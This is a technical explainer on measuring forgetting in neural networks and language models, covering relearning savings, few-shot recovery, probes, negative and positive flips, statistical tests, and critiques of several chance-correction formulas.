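The classical test is to teach the old material again and measure how much faster it goes. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a founder of experimental psychology, based nearly all his memory experiments on this method, as *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* explains. If L is the time needed to learn a list of syllables and L(t) the time needed to relearn it after a delay t, the savings are

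Q(t) = [L − L(t)] / L.

Savings are 0 if relearning takes as long as learning did, and 1 if nothing needs relearning. A network that needed 200 training steps to learn a task and 50 to relearn it has savings of 0.75, even if its accuracy just before relearning was zero.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied the idea to neural networks. By this measure, the forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments with sums was less severe, according to *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*

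That paper's experiments show that savings and accuracy can rank optimizers differently. Its networks learned to tell two classes of image apart, then two others, then the first two again, moving on each time after holding 90% accuracy for five steps. On handwritten digits, the optimizer RMSProp kept by far the most accuracy on the first pair, but plain gradient descent gave the greatest speed-up in relearning. On pictures of clothing, accuracy on the first pair fell below 0.1% with all four optimizers, so only relearning speed could rank them. The paper recommends reporting both measures, and considers relearning more important where limited resources make forgetting inevitable and quick recovery is essential.

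Fast relearning does not prove that the network remembered anything, because training on the second pair may have produced general features that help it learn any similar task faster. To rule this out, researchers have to compare how fast the network relearns the old task with how fast it learns a similar task it has never seen.

### Recovery from a few examples

Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, made this comparison, with relearning cut down to a few examples. They used five sequences of image-recognition tasks:

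| Sequence | Tasks | Content of each task |
|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs | 5 | Two new handwritten digits |
| CIFAR-100, ten random classes | 10 | Ten new classes of photographs |
| CIFAR-100, five random classes | 20 | Five new classes |
| CIFAR-100 by category | 20 | Five classes from one broad category |
| Rotated digits | 20 | All ten digits, turned a further 20 degrees |

They trained networks with six methods: plain sequential training; EWC; A-GEM, a version of GEM that needs less computation because it protects only the average loss on old tasks; experience replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training; DER++, which replays stored examples and also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs on them; and MER, a meta-learning method designed to make updates for different examples compatible.

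The researchers filled in the whole accuracy matrix five times. The first time, they tested the network without extra training. The other four times, they first trained it for ten steps on 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples from the task being tested. For a 20-task sequence, this takes 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 tests.

Without examples to help them, the networks with plain training often did little better than guessing on old tasks, while those trained with replay came close to their earlier accuracy. With five examples, the plainly trained networks nearly caught up. On some sequences, their accuracy improved significantly with only one or two examples per class. Examples helped clearly less on tasks that the networks had not yet learned, which shows that the recovery came from something the networks had kept about the old tasks and not from general learning speed.

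Inamdar and colleagues conclude that practitioners may be able to skip replay during training and instead adapt the model to an old task when they need it. Whether this works depends on how people use the model, because each test adapted the network to one task and measured accuracy on that task alone. If questions from 20 tasks arrive mixed together, someone has to know which task each question belongs to and keep an adapted copy of the model for each task.

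The tests on future tasks measure plasticity. Learning accuracy barely differed between methods, but accuracy on future tasks after ten examples differed a lot. EWC did well on the five digit pairs, but on the long sequences its accuracy on future tasks fell sharply after the first few updates. Its penalty for changing important weights presumably made it less and less able to adapt. Plain training and the replay methods improved slightly on the 20 random CIFAR-100 tasks. On the rotated digits, every method except EWC gained towards the end, when the digits had rotated nearly back to upright.

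### Per-shot plasticity and the learning curve area

Any fixed number of examples is somewhat arbitrary, which is a reason to summarise the whole curve. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, introduced the learning curve area for this purpose. They measured accuracy on each new task after 0, 1, 2 and up to β small batches of its training data. With Z(b) as the average over all tasks after b batches,

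LCA(β) = [Z(0) + Z(1) + … + Z(β)] / (β + 1).

Inamdar and colleagues point out that this is an average level of accuracy, which does not isolate the speed of adaptation. Their per-shot plasticity rescales a model's errors so that its worst result on the curve counts as 1 and its best as 0. It is the area under the rescaled curve, divided by the range of the number of examples. Values run from 0 to 1, and lower ones mean faster adaptation. (The formula printed in the paper does not quite match this verbal definition, which I follow here.)

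Suppose model A scores 70%, 75% and 80% after 0, 1 and 2 examples, and model B scores 20%, 38% and 40%. Measured over examples instead of batches, the learning curve area is 75% for A and 33% for B. A's rescaled errors are 1, 0.5 and 0, so its per-shot plasticity is (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. B's are 1, 0.1 and 0, which gives (0.55 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.3. B has the better (lower) per-shot plasticity because most of its improvement comes from the first example, even though A is far more accurate throughout.

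This may be why EWC was one of the two best methods by per-shot plasticity on the sequence of 20 random CIFAR-100 tasks, where its accuracy on future tasks declined. The learning rate is another possible explanation. On that sequence, Inamdar and colleagues adapted the EWC and plain networks with a rate of 0.2 and the others with rates of 0.03 to 0.1. On the sequence by category, where all methods had a rate of 0.2, A-GEM finished with the best per-shot plasticity.

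Most methods did not adapt any faster as the sequence went on. The researchers then added a step before each task that adjusts the weights so that the network learns more from a few examples of the next three tasks. Adaptation then sped up over the 20-task CIFAR-100 sequences. But this step needs examples from tasks the network has not reached, so whoever trains the model has to delay each update until those examples are available.

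### Features that outlast the output layer

Researchers can examine the features more directly by freezing the network and training a new output layer, called a probe, as Chen and colleagues did. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) defines shallow forgetting as the change in the network's own accuracy on a task since it learned that task, and deep forgetting as the same change in a probe's accuracy.

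In experiments with three collections of photographs, replaying a small share of the old data prevented deep forgetting. Preventing shallow forgetting required far more replay, and the gap between the two closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. The proposed explanation is that a few stored examples form tight clusters in the feature space. Many different boundaries separate these clusters perfectly, but most of them misclassify many other images from the old tasks. Networks pretrained on large photo collections had almost no deep forgetting, even with minimal replay.

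Without any replay, features do decay. In the directions that the output layer uses, old classes soon become indistinguishable from classes that the network has never seen. A remnant survives in other directions, but weight decay, a common rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, wears it down. In the analysis by Lanzillotta and colleagues, the mean of the remnant shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it halves about every 14,000 steps. A skill that is merely hard to retrieve after one update may therefore be lost after several more. (Weight decay also limits the growth of competing features, so its net effect can go either way.)

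Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, measured forgetting in the same language models in three ways. They used the model's own output layer, a probe, and the features alone, which they grouped into clusters to check how well the clusters matched the true classes. The main comparison covered ten models of up to about 600 million weights, which learned sequences of 5 to 15 classification tasks.

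The three measurements gave different results for the same models. For text-generating models with plain training, backward transfer measured through the output layer averaged −86.7 points. Backward transfer measured through the probe was close to zero for most models, and the values from the features alone were in between.

Kim and colleagues retrained only the output layer of three text-generating models. Joint training reached 96.4%. The last three methods in the table use replay or distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another network's outputs.

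| Training method | Final accuracy (%) | After retuning the output layer (%) | Share of the gap to joint training recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 11.1 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| L2KD | 40.7 | 95.6 | 98.5 |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.6 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| PCLL | 41.6 | 94.5 | 96.6 |

After the repair, plain training was still 21.7 points short of joint training, a rough estimate of what the features had lost. The shortfall was about 44 points on FewRel and close to zero on TACRED, even though both are data sets for identifying relations between things named in a sentence.

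A retuned output layer might also learn a task afresh, from features that were good enough before the sequence began. The paper's figures can be used to check this, because the researchers retuned the layer both just before and just after the model trained on each task. Accuracy was 71 to 76 points higher after training, averaged over models and data sets, so the training had generally taught the models something that retuning alone could not. On TACRED, however, the difference was only 4.9 points for one model trained with L2KD, so that model's high accuracy after retuning is no evidence of retention. With the probe, the difference averaged less than 5 points, so the probe's near-zero forgetting is weak evidence that the models kept what the sequence had taught them.

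The retuning in the table adapts the layer separately to each task before the test, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a working repair. A more practical version retunes the layer once, using about one stored example per class from all tasks so far. In four trials with a model of about a billion weights, this raised final accuracy by 23.8 points on average.

Measuring the features can also reveal differences in plasticity that do not show up in accuracy. Kim and colleagues compared full training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on a set of banking questions. Measured through the output layer, both lost more than 82 points. Measured in the features, LoRA lost less on old tasks (1.9 points against 3.7) but also gained less on new ones (2.7 against 6.1).

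### When new answers crowd out old ones

Accuracy on an old class can fall even when nothing has been forgotten. K-nearest-neighbours (kNN) stores all its training images and gives a new image the most common label among the stored images most similar to it. It keeps every cat image, but once it has also stored many images of lynxes that look like cats, it will misclassify some cats. Melton, Brito da Silva and Wunsch (2026), in *New Metrics for Disambiguating Feature Overlap and Catastrophic Forgetting*, call this overshadowing.

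Their Overlap Index measures how much the examples of different classes overlap, either in the raw data or in a network's features, and updates as new examples arrive. They tested it on artificial data with two classes whose distance apart they could adjust. A second measure, the Overshadowing and Forgetting Index, combines the overlap with each class's recall, the share of that class's examples that the model gets right. One component measures how much of a fall in performance is due to forgetting, and another measures how much is due to overshadowing.

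The researchers applied the method to kNN and a convolutional neural network, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They presented the data either shuffled or one class after another. kNN showed no forgetting in any run, as it should, which is a sensible check on the method. When the photographs were presented class by class, kNN's overshadowing grew as recall fell. In the neural network, class-by-class training produced forgetting that increased with each new class, and only brief spikes of overshadowing. But the paper is a short student abstract that presents its results as curves and gives no formulas, so the neural network's reported split between forgetting and overshadowing is hard to verify.

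Something similar can happen with facts in a language model. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts, one after another, to a model with four billion weights. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained the model on each fact as a repeated statement, it later answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

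Over three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. Of its 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact it had learned later. Yet the earlier facts had left a trace in the log-probability that the model assigned to a plain statement of each one. In these 54 cases, a median of 69% of the original increase in log-probability remained.

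The 69% is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the probability fell by more than that figure suggests. If learning had raised the log-probability by 10 (in natural logarithms), the statement would still be about 1,000 times as likely as before the model learned it, but only about 1/22 as likely as just afterwards. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the facts are recoverable. The model also got worse at general knowledge and arithmetic tests, so some of the failures may reflect broader damage.

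### Measures that still vary when accuracy is zero

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) describes accuracy and similar scores as a partial view of how a network's behaviour has changed, though they are often easier to obtain. For example, an image classifier usually assigns a probability to every class, through a final step called softmax, but accuracy uses only its answer, which is the most probable class.

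Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026) propose six measures that use the probabilities in *The Gentle Collapse*. In their example, two models both misclassify an image of class 0. Model A assigns the four classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, and model B assigns 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Below, p is the probability of the true class, r is its rank and C is the number of classes. Higher values are better, and a task's score is the mean over its test images.

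| Measure | Formula for one image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion margin | 1 + p − highest probability | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label rank | 1 − (r − 1) / (C − 1) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Log rank | 1 − ln r / ln C | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | (C − r) / [(C − 1) × r] | 0.33 | 0 |
| True-label confidence | p | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Normalised KL | 1 − min(−ln p, ln C) / ln C | 0.47 | 0 |

They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five tasks of 20 classes, with 2,000 stored examples for replay, and calculated the measures for each class after every pass over the data. Accuracy on a class was exactly zero in 31 observations. The middle half of the values in these observations ranged from 0.32 to 0.50 for confusion margin and from 0.60 to 0.76 for true-label rank. Two of the six measures, true-label confidence (0.00 to 0.01) and normalised KL (0.02 to 0.04), were also near zero.

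Anwar and colleagues interpret the spread as different degrees of forgetting, but it may show less than that. If the true class has a probability of almost zero, the confusion margin is roughly 1 minus the highest probability, so it mainly measures how confident the network was in its wrong answer. That confidence may be unrelated to what the network remembers. The median true-label rank of 0.65 puts the right class at about 36th out of 100 on average, compared with about 50th for random ordering. The study did not test whether classes with higher values are quicker to relearn, which would be the natural way to validate the measures.

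They are useful during training, however. Choosing which old examples to replay by each class's recent trend in log rank reduced forgetting from 53.2 to 44.5 points and raised final accuracy from 36.3% to 41.7%. Using the trend in accuracy worked less well (50.7 points and 37.8%), because accuracy on a class moves in jumps. Using the trend in ordinary training loss worked about as well as log rank (43.7 points and 41.4%), so the benefit does not depend on the new measures.

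### Does an unretrieved skill count as lost?

One can argue that a skill is lost if it fails to appear in normal use, whatever remains inside the network. Features that a probe could decode don't help a user who gets a wrong answer. Most users have no labelled examples with which to adapt the model, and may not notice that it needs adapting. Kim and colleagues partly agree. They recommend using the model's own output layer to report task accuracy, and warn against treating recoverable performance as performance in deployment.

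The opposing argument is that lost skills and skills that are hard to retrieve need different amounts of repair. In the experiments of Inamdar and colleagues, ten steps on a handful of examples restored much of what plain training seemed to have destroyed. On FewRel, retuning the output layer still left a gap of 44 points, so the rest of the network needed work too. A team cannot tell from a low score alone which repair is needed.

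I think the decision to release an update should rest on the unaided score, because that is the accuracy users will get. The exception is a product that everyone adapts before use, such as a robot whose owner first demonstrates each chore five times. The relevant score for that robot is its accuracy after the five demonstrations. The work needed to restore a skill matters when an update has failed and someone has to decide what to do next.

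If the aim is to delete information, a low unaided score is not enough to show that the information is gone. O'Neill and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which researchers recovered supposedly deleted facts from a model's internal states or by rephrasing the question.

| Decision | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a model for use as it is | Unaided accuracy on old and new tasks |
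| Whether to release a model that users will adapt first | Accuracy after the number of examples they will have |
| Which model to keep for future tasks with little data | Few-shot accuracy on tasks not yet learned, with per-shot plasticity as a measure of speed |
| Whether an old task will be cheap to bring back | Relearning savings, compared with a similar task never learned |
| Whether to repair the output layer or the whole network | Accuracy with a retuned output layer, compared with joint training |
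| Whether to add old data or look for better features | Overlap between classes |
| Which old examples to replay during training | Recent trend in loss or log rank |
| Whether deleted information is really gone | Probes, rephrased questions and log-probabilities |

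## Gains and losses on single questions within one task

Two models can have the same accuracy on a task but get different questions right. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of an image-recognition network, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both recognised 78.3% of the test images in ImageNet, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If one copy was right and the other wrong in every disagreement, replacing one with the other would change 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5.2% from wrong to right, because the copies are equally accurate.

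Backward transfer and the forgetting measure would both be zero for this replacement, because they are computed from the accuracy on a whole task. Finding the answers that changed from right to wrong requires keeping both models' results for every test question and comparing them.

### Counting flips

A negative flip is a test question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Here is an invented update, tested on 1,000 questions:

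| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 (negative flips) |
| Old model wrong | 90 (positive flips) | 110 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. The negative flip rate, as Yan and colleagues define it, is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all questions, here 6%. The positive flip rate is 9%, and the change in accuracy is always the second minus the first:

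change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

The two accuracies determine the difference between gains and losses but barely limit how many there are of each. On 1,000 questions, a rise from 80% to 83% could come from 30 gains and no losses, or from 200 gains and 170 losses.

A negative flip rate can never exceed the new model's error rate, so accurate models tend to have low rates whether or not they are consistent with their predecessors. Two other measures allow for this. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, divide the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. They call the result negative flip impact, and it is the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. Yan and colleagues divide by the rate one would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated:

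relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate / [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate].

A relative rate of 100% means that the new model does no better on questions the old model got right than on the rest. To complicate matters, Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the name "negative flip rate" for a different fraction, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong. The four figures for the invented update and for the two copies of ResNet-152 are:

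| Measure | Negative flips divided by | Invented update | ResNet-152 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate (Yan and colleagues) | All questions | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Negative flip rate (Sheng and Lu) | Questions the old model got right | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Negative flip impact | Questions the new model gets wrong | 35% | 24% |
| Relative negative flip rate | Flips expected from unrelated errors | 44% | 31% |

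The plain rate is most useful for estimating how many answers an update will break. The relative rate is better for comparing pairs of models. Two copies of ResNet-18, a much smaller network with an error rate of about 30%, had a negative flip rate of 6.4%, compared with 5.2% for ResNet-152. But the relative rates are 30% and 31%, so the larger network has fewer negative flips only because it makes fewer errors.

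### Flips when language models are updated

Cai and colleagues measured flips in parsers that turn a spoken request, such as a question about traffic, into a structured command. When they replaced the pretrained language model inside the parser with a larger one, the share of requests parsed perfectly rose from 85.7% to 87.0%. The negative flip rate, which is the share of requests that the old parser got right and the new one got wrong, was 3.3%, so the new parser must have corrected about 4.6% of the requests. Negative flips made up a quarter of the new parser's errors.

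Sheng and Lu studied six updates from one released open language model to another, all with seven to nine billion weights. Five of the updates replaced a model with a close successor, such as Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. Yet on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, each of the five successors failed 10 to 17 exercises that the old model had solved. The old models had solved between 43 and 125 of the exercises they were scored on.

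The old model's confidence helps predict which correct answers an update will break on multiple-choice questions, but it is a poor guide to which working programs will break. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a randomly chosen negative flip had lower old-model confidence than a randomly chosen surviving answer in 74% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the update. On HumanEval, a programming test, the figure was between 44% and 64%, where 50% would be chance.

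Keeping the old model to answer some of the questions does not easily solve the problem either. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of questions with the highest estimated risk to the old model and the rest to the new one. In one case this caught 40% of the negative flips, but the old model also gets some of the questions sent to it wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Only one of the three examples they discuss in detail had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

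Flips can also show how far the damage from an update spreads. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model is trained on new facts and then retested on other facts connected to them through one to five links. The experiment counts only facts that the model had answered correctly before, and repeats the questions word for word. Fifty unrelated questions act as a control, to separate general damage from errors that spread from the new facts. This control is rather small, since the true rate of loss on unrelated facts could be as high as 6% even if the model still got all 50 right.

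Other studies count flips when something besides the model's knowledge changes. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures which queries get worse when a system that looks up documents before answering gets a new search component. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the negative flip rate to limit how many correct answers models give up as they learn to decline unanswerable questions. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) found that an image classifier that was harder to fool overall could still be fooled on some images where its predecessor had withstood every attack they tried.

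### Training a new model to keep the old right answers

Yan and colleagues also tried to reduce negative flips during training. Ordinary distillation trains the new network to copy the old network's mistakes as well as its right answers. Their focal distillation penalises every difference between the two networks' output scores, but gives six times as much weight to training images that the old network classified correctly.

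They tested this with two ResNet-18 networks trained on the same data. The old network had an error rate of 30.2%. The positive flip rates in the table below follow from the other figures, since the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate.

| How the new network was trained | New error rate (%) | Negative flips (%) | Positive flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
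| Ordinary distillation | 31.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Distillation only on images the old network got right | 31.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Focal distillation | 30.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Focal distillation cut negative flips by almost two thirds and barely affected accuracy. But it cut positive flips just as much, so it mostly made the new network's answers more like the old one's, whether right or wrong. This is harmless when the new network is no more accurate than the old one, but it matters more when the new network is better, as when Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50. With ordinary training, 4.9% of answers changed from right to wrong and 9.3% from wrong to right. With focal distillation, the figures were 2.9% and 6.8%. The method therefore lost about five corrections for every four new mistakes it prevented. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse a new mistake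 is for users than an old one that remains.

Focal distillation helped much less when the new network had more classes to learn, which is closer to continual learning. Yan and colleagues trained an old network on 500 ImageNet classes and a new one on all 1,000, then tested both on images from the original 500. Focal distillation lowered the negative flip rate only from 8.1% to 7.1%. Some of these flips will be due to the new network having more classes to choose from, not to forgetting. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes a method for this situation. For images from the old classes, it preserves the margin by which the correct class outscores the others. According to the paper, the network may learn the new classes less well as a result.

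### Can one fact make up for another?

Whether flips matter when the average is unchanged depends on what the questions stand for. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that pretrained knowledge consists of separate items that cannot replace each other. Knowing one American president does not compensate for forgetting another. They therefore sort every question into one of four outcomes:

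- retention, if the model is right before and after the update;
- forgetting, if it is right before and wrong after;
- backward transfer, if it is wrong before and right after;
- non-acquisition, if it is wrong both times.

Harmon and colleagues use a forgetting rate F, which is the same as the negative flip rate of Yan and colleagues, and a "backward transfer", which is the positive flip rate. Their backward transfer can never be negative, unlike that of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, which is a net change. Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to nearly 30 pairs of models and found low to moderate forgetting in most kinds of post-training, the further training a language model gets after its initial training on large amounts of text.

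The argument is convincing for facts. If a model has forgotten the dose of one medicine and learned the dose of another, a doctor who needs the first is worse off. The argument is weaker for skills. A test of addition usually contains a random selection of sums, and no single sum matters much by itself. If a model gets 47 + 85 wrong after an update but now gets 36 + 78 right, its ability to add may be unchanged. Even for skills, flips are informative if they have a pattern, for example if all the lost sums involve carrying a digit.

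Harmon and colleagues also show that their measure finds more forgetting than the drop in average accuracy does. This is bound to happen, since

F = drop in accuracy + positive flip rate.

Every positive flip, even one due to luck, widens the gap between the two measures, so F being the larger of the two is not evidence of real losses. Showing that losses are real requires knowing how many flips luck would produce.

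### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question before the update and a wrong one after it, without any forgetting. Harmon and colleagues try to subtract such cases. They assume that each answer comes either from knowledge or from a random guess, with all k options equally likely, and that guesses before and after the update are independent.

Wrong answers then make up (k − 1)/k of all guesses, and lucky ones the remaining 1/k. There is one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers, so at accuracy a the share of questions that the model gets right by luck is

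(1 − a) / (k − 1).

At 80% accuracy with four options, this is 20/3 = 6.7%, so the model really knows 73.3% of the answers. To estimate the forgetting due to chance, Harmon and colleagues multiply the lucky share before the update by the error rate after it:

F_chance = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_after).

They subtract this from F and set negative results to zero:

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0).

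They subtract the same amount from the positive flip rate, because the corresponding formula for gains has the same value.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues give the example of accuracy falling from 80% to 70% on a test with four options. They put raw forgetting at 10%, which implies that there were no gains, and corrected forgetting at about 6%. But their formula gives F_chance = 0.067 × 0.30 = 2%, so corrected forgetting is 8%. The conference version of the paper (2026) has the same 6% figure and the same formula.

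The example also has no gains, which is a problem. A model that guesses anew on every question it doesn't know should get some questions right that it previously got wrong. The lack of gains suggests that the model repeats its earlier guesses, in which case there is no luck to correct for.

A more serious flaw is that the formula gives a positive forgetting score for a model that has not changed. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy on questions with four options, and guesses at random each time on the 26.7% of questions it has not learned to answer. On the first test, it guesses right on a quarter of these, which is 6.7% of all questions. On the second test, it gets three quarters of those wrong, so 5% of all questions are negative flips. F_chance is only 0.067 × 0.20 = 1.3%, so the formula gives 3.7% forgetting when the correct value is zero.

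The formula's second factor is wrong because it is the error rate over all questions, 20%. The model did not know the answer to a question it previously guessed right, and if it still does not know, it will get that question wrong 75% of the time.

A correct formula follows from the same assumptions. The share of questions that the model knew before the update and no longer knows is

[F − (1 − a_after) / k] × [k / (k − 1)]².

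The subtraction removes the flips that guessing would cause if the model had lost nothing. If the model has lost some facts, the subtraction removes slightly too much, and the model also still guesses some of the lost answers correctly. The last factor corrects for both. For the unchanged model, the formula gives (5% − 5%) × 1.78 = 0, as it should. For the invented update with 60 losses and 90 gains, if the questions had four options, it gives (6% − 4.25%) × 1.78 = 3.1%, compared with 4.9% from the formula of Harmon and colleagues.

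Neither formula is reliable if its assumptions are wrong, and they often will be. A language model that does not know an answer usually still gives one option a higher probability than the others, so it tends to pick that option again. This produces fewer chance flips than uniform guessing would, so a correction that assumes uniform guessing can remove real losses.

Harmon and colleagues compared their correction with a measure based on repeated runs, which counts a question only if two runs of the old model are both right or both wrong, and the same holds for two runs of the new model. The two measures correlate closely across their tests, but they could do so even if one were consistently too high. For the unchanged model that guesses afresh, true forgetting is zero, while the formula gives 3.7% and the two-run measure would give about 1.1%.

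### Testing whether the net change is real

In the invented update, accuracy rose from 80% to 83% on 1,000 questions. A common test of whether such a rise could be luck treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.74 points, so the 3-point rise is 1.73 standard errors. This gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally accurate. The improvement would not be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

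But both models answered the same questions, and they agree on most of them because some questions are easy for both and others are hard for both. The test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 takes this into account by using only the questions on which the models differ. If neither model is better, each of these questions is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

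(b − c)² / (b + c).

For 60 losses and 90 gains, the test statistic is 30² / 150 = 6.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.014 under a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The exact calculation, from the probabilities of 150 coin tosses, gives about 0.018. The same 3-point rise in the same data is now significant.

The advantage of the paired comparison comes from the agreement between the models. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect about 302 flips instead of 150. The statistic for a 3-point rise would then be 900/302 = 3.0, with a p-value of 0.08, the same as in the unpaired comparison. With only 5 losses and 35 gains, the statistic would be 900/40 = 22.5, which is very strong evidence for the same 3-point rise.

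In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapt the test to check whether a changed model has become worse. They count the losses among the flips and calculate the exact probability of getting at least that many heads when tossing a fair coin once for each flip. They developed this for methods that make language models more efficient, such as storing numbers with fewer bits, but it works equally well for models that have been trained further.

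On about 25,000 questions, they compared two ways of running Llama 3.1 with some of its numbers cut to eight bits. Both changed about the same number of answers, as the table shows:

| What was stored or calculated in eight bits | Flips in both directions | Change in accuracy | p-value for a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Attention and its stored values | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |

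Both models would have failed a rule that allows at most 5% flips, but passed one that allows a 2-point fall in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that one should look at the balance of losses and gains rather than the number of flips.

That is right for average accuracy, but it does not answer the objection of Harmon and colleagues. In the invented update, the one-sided test for a decline gives a p-value above 0.99 because the gains outnumber the losses, yet 60 answers that were right are now wrong. The test only shows whether one model is more accurate than the other on questions of this kind, so it cannot be used to tell whether the new model has lost particular facts.

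The test also gives a quick estimate of how many questions an evaluation needs. If the models are equally accurate, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(flip rate / number of questions). With a flip rate of 9%, the standard error is 0.19 points for 25,000 questions and 0.95 points for 1,000. A fall of 0.8 points would therefore be strong evidence of a real loss in the larger evaluation, but could easily be due to chance in the smaller one.

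To save time, Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two later comparisons. The method is sensible for checking a compressed model, but I would not use it to check for forgetting, because the questions that the old model got right all ten times are the best ones for detecting a lost fact.

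### Running the old model twice

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Evaluators can measure how many of these flips randomness causes by running the old model twice on the whole test and counting the questions that change between right and wrong.

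Suppose the old model always gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 200. Its accuracy is about 80%. Even without an update, two runs would differ by about 50 negative and 50 positive flips. If a new model then shows 60 negative flips compared with the old one, most of them would probably have happened anyway. If the old model's two runs had differed on only four questions, nearly all of the 60 would come from the update.

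Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, does not remove all the noise. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the scores flipped. Different hardware or software raised this to 2.4–2.8%. The scores flip because computers add long lists of numbers in varying orders, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks. Sheng and Lu used temperature zero and regard their flips as reproducible, but some are probably noise of this kind. Such noise is unlikely to explain the losses on HumanEval, which were at least 8% of the old models' correct programs.

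A single repeat measures the overall noise but doesn't show which questions have changed. In the earlier example, an update might turn 100 of the old model's 200 uncertain questions into certain successes and the other 100 into certain failures. Comparing one run of each model would then show about 50 losses and 50 gains, the same as comparing two runs of the old model. Yet the updated model always fails on 100 questions that the old model got right half the time. Detecting this requires running both models several times and comparing their success rates on each question.

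Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, did this with ten runs on each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. He borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to tell whether a single patient has really improved. The method divides the change in a question's success rate by the standard error of that change, and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. By this criterion, 15.3% of the questions improved, 12.7% got worse and 72% showed no reliable change. The new version did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law, which the average alone does not show.

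However, the criterion is too lenient for uncertain questions. Cacioli uses one standard error for all questions, and it is small because most questions are always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. For the Qwen update, a difference of two answers out of ten is enough to count as reliable. If both versions each had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, they would differ by at least that much about half the time by luck. Most of the changes he found were much larger, so the main result still holds. Half of the questions with a reliable change shifted by nine or more answers out of ten, far more than luck could explain.

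For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli compared the repeated runs with a single run at temperature zero. The single run showed 329 flips, 83 of which (25%) were on questions without a reliable change. It showed no flip on 179 of the 425 questions with a reliable change. Some of those 179 changes may be noise, because the criterion was lenient, but a list of flips from a single run is still an unreliable guide to which facts a model has lost.

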